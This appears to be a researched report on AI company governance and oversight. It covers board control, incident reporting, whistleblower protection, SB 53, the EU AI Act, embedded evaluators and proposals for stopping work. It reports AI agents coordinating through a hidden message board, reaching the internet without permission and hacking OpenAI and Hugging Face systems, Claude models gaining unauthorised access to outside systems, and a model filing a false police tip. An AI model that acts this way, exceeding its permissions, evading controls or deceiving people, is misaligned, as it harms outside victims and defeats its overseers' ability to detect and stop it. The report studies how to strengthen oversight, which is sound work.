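Other companies have fewer such restraints to test. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025. They can replace the board, which can replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai oversees Google DeepMind, a division of the company. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal structure, partly so that no single company would control very powerful AI, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

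Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and board chair, held about three-fifths of the shareholder votes in 2025. If directors tried to dismiss him, he could remove them first.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. It started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 2024. According to a Reuters report (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026), SpaceX's share sale concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's spread it among seven founders. When New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety in October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath, but the council had to subpoena SpaceXAI (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*).

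| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the Foundation's board can replace | The chief executive, or the Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The board, if the trust's four directors agree | The chief executive, or the board if it steps in |
| Google | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace | Its executives, or Alphabet's board |
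| Meta | In practice, nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent | Musk |

The last two rows are simple because the founders control both companies. Investors would find it very hard to reverse a good decision by Zuckerberg or Musk, but nobody inside either company can reverse a bad one.

The powers in the first two rows are useful, but directors can use them only on what they know about. Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board, which could dismiss the chief executive at any time, had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

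## Can staff and outsiders see and stop what happens inside?

Even people much closer to the work than Toner was can miss what it means. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's staff saw signs of serious trouble nearly eight weeks before the company understood it. During training runs and tests of hacking ability, AI agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, reached the internet without permission, and broke into computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody told the agents to do this, but people decided how closely to watch them, whether to stop them, and when to restart them.

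### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or decided |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
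| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and switched it off |
| 7 July | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July had to decide whether to restart. They didn't know that agents had been leaving one another messages, although another team had seen this in May. This was a hidden profile, since the people making the decision lacked a fact that their colleagues had. They repaired the service and let the tests continue, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident.

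Missing information explains the advice of 27 June less well, because the responders had already traced the activity to the right test. They may have expected odd behaviour from a test designed to show how well models could hack, much as the crews at Minot expected harmless missiles. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while." People who have seen several harmless incidents can easily assume that the next one is harmless too.

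OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since its engineers improved their monitoring during the investigation, when they knew what to look for.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The alert on 27 June was real, so this rule would have required a pause, but only if somebody had classed the alert as severe. Staff who thought the activity was a normal part of the test might not have done so.

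Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour more closely than the staff's decisions. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to analyse the incident. They published 91 pages, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. That excludes the May sighting and the 27 June advice. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its response process and that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation.

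State officials may learn more because they can subpoena messages that a company would leave out of its own report, but subpoenas usually come after the harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### What Anthropic took months to find

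Anthropic also had incidents, and it noticed them later. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began searching about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, says the earliest took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken even longer to find them.

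On 18 July another Claude model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable".

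The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it was doing a routine task. A company that monitors only its most powerful models, and only during tests of dangerous abilities, will miss mistakes like this one.

OpenAI's staff saw the trouble but misjudged it, so better rules for stopping work would have helped more than better monitoring. Anthropic, which took months to find its own, would have gained more from better monitoring. Neither change would help the public much unless the company then told someone outside the company what it had found.

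Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's cases but only partly true of OpenAI's, since Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Victims can reveal an attack on themselves, but nobody outside the company would notice a dangerous change to what an unreleased model learns to value.

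### Staff who speak up or leave

Employees can tell outsiders about dangers that no victim would notice, and some have resigned to do it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and said the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Unlike Rotblat in 1944, Coxon could give his reasons. But a resignation removes a doubter from the company, and people who have left can't see what happens inside afterwards.

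In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to their shares, but Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

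OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* now says the opposite, telling employees that they may report to government agencies, including that commission and California's attorney general. The January 2026 version promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI has also had an anonymous telephone line since April 2024.

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 may make staff doubt that promise. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three for what it called a "breach of trust", and that they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company defended its decision. A company has to be able to dismiss people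 who misuse confidential information, but employees who can't tell whether their fired colleagues misused it or only embarrassed the company have good reason to stay quiet. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) concludes that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

AIWI, a group that advises people inside AI companies, warns them that raising a concern internally may increase their risk of retaliation. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. Suppose 950 people report internally and 50 go to an agency, and companies punish 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Internal reporters would make up 90% of the cases but face about half the risk of those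 who went to an agency (9.5% against 20%). To compare the risks, staff would also need to know how many people reported each way without retaliation, which court records don't show.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some employees who report dangers. An AI company can't punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and notices something strange may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected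 lawbreaking, and building a dangerous model may not break any law.

### What companies must report

SB 53 also requires companies to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical incident, three of which require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

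OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so only the fourth category could cover the Hugging Face attack, but whether it does is arguable. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could disagree about how far they deceived the company and what its test was designed to provoke. OpenAI would have to decide first whether the attack qualifies, because the state may not know about it.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model escapes oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the public doesn't see the summaries, and a company doesn't have to publish a detailed report on a model until it releases the model, so a model could do months of internal work before the public knew it existed.

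A company also writes the framework that the state holds it to. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework largely covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the company's older and stricter Preparedness Framework also covers internal ones. California can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI breaks the newer framework, but the company may face no penalty beyond embarrassment for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

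The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company puts a model on the market. The research model that did most of the damage was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part, so the duty may have applied to some of the incident. If the research model had done the same damage alone, the EU might have had no right to a report.

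The simplest fix would be to base the reporting duty on what a model did, not on whether anyone could buy it. A law could require a report whenever a company's model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, or the company finds that a model has defeated its controls. Companies would object to reporting hundreds of trivial cases, so a regulator could accept a monthly list of minor ones and require prompt reports only of the rest, as long as someone outside the company sometimes checked how it had sorted them.

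### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

A company can report only what it has noticed. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-level access, might notice what the company missed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Such testing also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

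In September 2026, after details of the attack came out, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, but the two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its findings. The company was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

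METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

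METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it. A second opinion from people with no stake in Anthropic's sales is a real improvement on having only the company's, but readers still have to take it on trust. Redaction was lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered whether AI companies' agents might misbehave. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported almost no other redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Companies probably guard evidence about how they do research more closely, because a competitor could use it.

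OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

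Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which its staff study how well OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception. Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about such models. However, it takes no payment from OpenAI, can report which requests the company refused, and will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

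Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He welcomes the whole programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

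Access to people may matter more than access to models. Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI refuses. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

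If Apollo's team had worked at OpenAI in May under these terms, a member of the team that saw the message board could have approached them in person, but the conversation would have had to wait until OpenAI knew about it. Some employees would have talked to the evaluators without waiting. Others, particularly after the autumn dismissals, would have decided that what they had seen probably wasn't important. With access to Slack, the evaluators might have found the discussion without an employee having to risk telling them.

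### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the voluntary accord on AI standards. Under its main steps, each company would set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalty for a company that ignores it, although its text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers might later turn the steps into law.

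The design resembles the way listed companies check their accounts. But financial auditors work to published standards, and a company that misleads them can face prosecution. Auditors of AI controls have no agreed definition of a good control. Under the accord, the company also chooses the auditor, and its own directors receive the findings. At Meta or SpaceX, where the founder controls the board, a critical report could go to directors who can't act on it without the founder's consent.

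Companies have done part of this. Anthropic's evaluators started work within weeks, and OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. But evaluators who study a model don't necessarily check, as an auditor would, whether alarms reach the right people and whether anyone acts on them. The companies aim to convene the board committees by the end of January 2027.

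### A name, a supervisor and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or stop an action in time to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to use that power. Rikard Rosenbacke and his co-authors think AI companies lose control by delegating it step by step until nobody is in a position to refuse. They propose three remedies.

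A named person would be responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. Before anyone acted on a decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it, then add the outcome later. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

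OpenAI's report attributes the advice of 27 June to "on-call response staff". Under this proposal, the record would name a person and show whether anybody had disagreed. Naming someone could easily produce a scapegoat, because the person on call at a weekend is seldom the one who chose to run the tests without monitoring. The named person would therefore be senior, and the record would include the earlier decisions that led to the final one. A later review would judge whether that person had considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not whether things turned out well. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people think more carefully when they expect to explain how they decided.

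The second remedy is a supervisor who can stop the work. The paper proposes introducing one gradually, since companies are unlikely to accept it immediately. Each company would first publish who holds which power, a step it can take alone and without slowing down. A contract could then give an outsider the authority to stop work, and a law could eventually make the arrangement permanent. The paper cites banking supervision, which also began by agreement and later became compulsory.

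Each company would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose Larkfield builds a new version of its model every four weeks, and its safety team needs six weeks to check each version, one at a time. After 24 weeks it has built six versions and checked four. If AI then halves the building time, the next 24 weeks produce twelve versions and the team again checks four, which leaves ten unchecked. Publishing both times would reveal the growing backlog long before an accident did. But Larkfield could shorten its checking time by checking less, so it would also have to publish what each check covered.

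A claim to control would also need evidence. The paper asks for a named owner, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. It prefers a company's admission that it has never stopped anything to a description of its procedures. By this standard, an emergency stop that no one has tried is only a claim. OpenAI's committee partly meets the standard, since its chair testified to two formal delays.

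The paper supports starting small by examining fifty older safeguards, such as referees and the automatic halts on stock exchanges. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This history is encouraging, though it may overstate how often small starts succeed, because safeguards that survived are easier to find than those that failed. Publishing names and dates is also easy for a company, so it might agree to do it. For the same reason, agreement alone would reveal little about how the company would behave when stopping was expensive.

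### Who can see, warn and stop today

The powers to see a danger, warn the public about it, and stop the work currently belong to different people. An outsider who sees a danger may have no right to tell anyone, and even one who can warn the public may be unable to stop the work.

| Outsider | What they can see | Whom they can warn | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | What the company agrees to show | The public, after redactions, and sometimes the board | Nothing |
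| Former staff | What they saw before leaving | Anyone, within the limits of confidentiality law | Nothing |
| Victims of an attack | The attack on their own systems | The police and the public | That attack, if they notice it in time |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Other authorities; the public gets combined figures | Nothing directly, but it can seek fines |
| European Union | Reports and documents on models sold there | Member states and the public | The sale of those models |
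| US government | What companies volunteer or an order obtains | Anyone it chooses | Access to a model, as its order of June 2026 did |

The governments with the strongest powers to stop a model can use them most easily after its release. None of these outsiders has a standing right, tested in practice, to halt a company's training run or internal test. Embedded evaluators are the most likely to see a problem during training or internal testing, but they can only try to persuade the company to act or, if their contract allows it, tell its board.

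A company could close part of this gap with a contract that lets an embedded evaluator pause a particular test for 48 hours, long enough for a board committee to meet and decide whether the test should continue. Five false alarms in a year would delay those tests by ten days in total, while the company's other work continued. On 27 June, a two-day pause would have given OpenAI's responders time to ask whether anyone else had seen agents behave this way, and the team from May could have told them.
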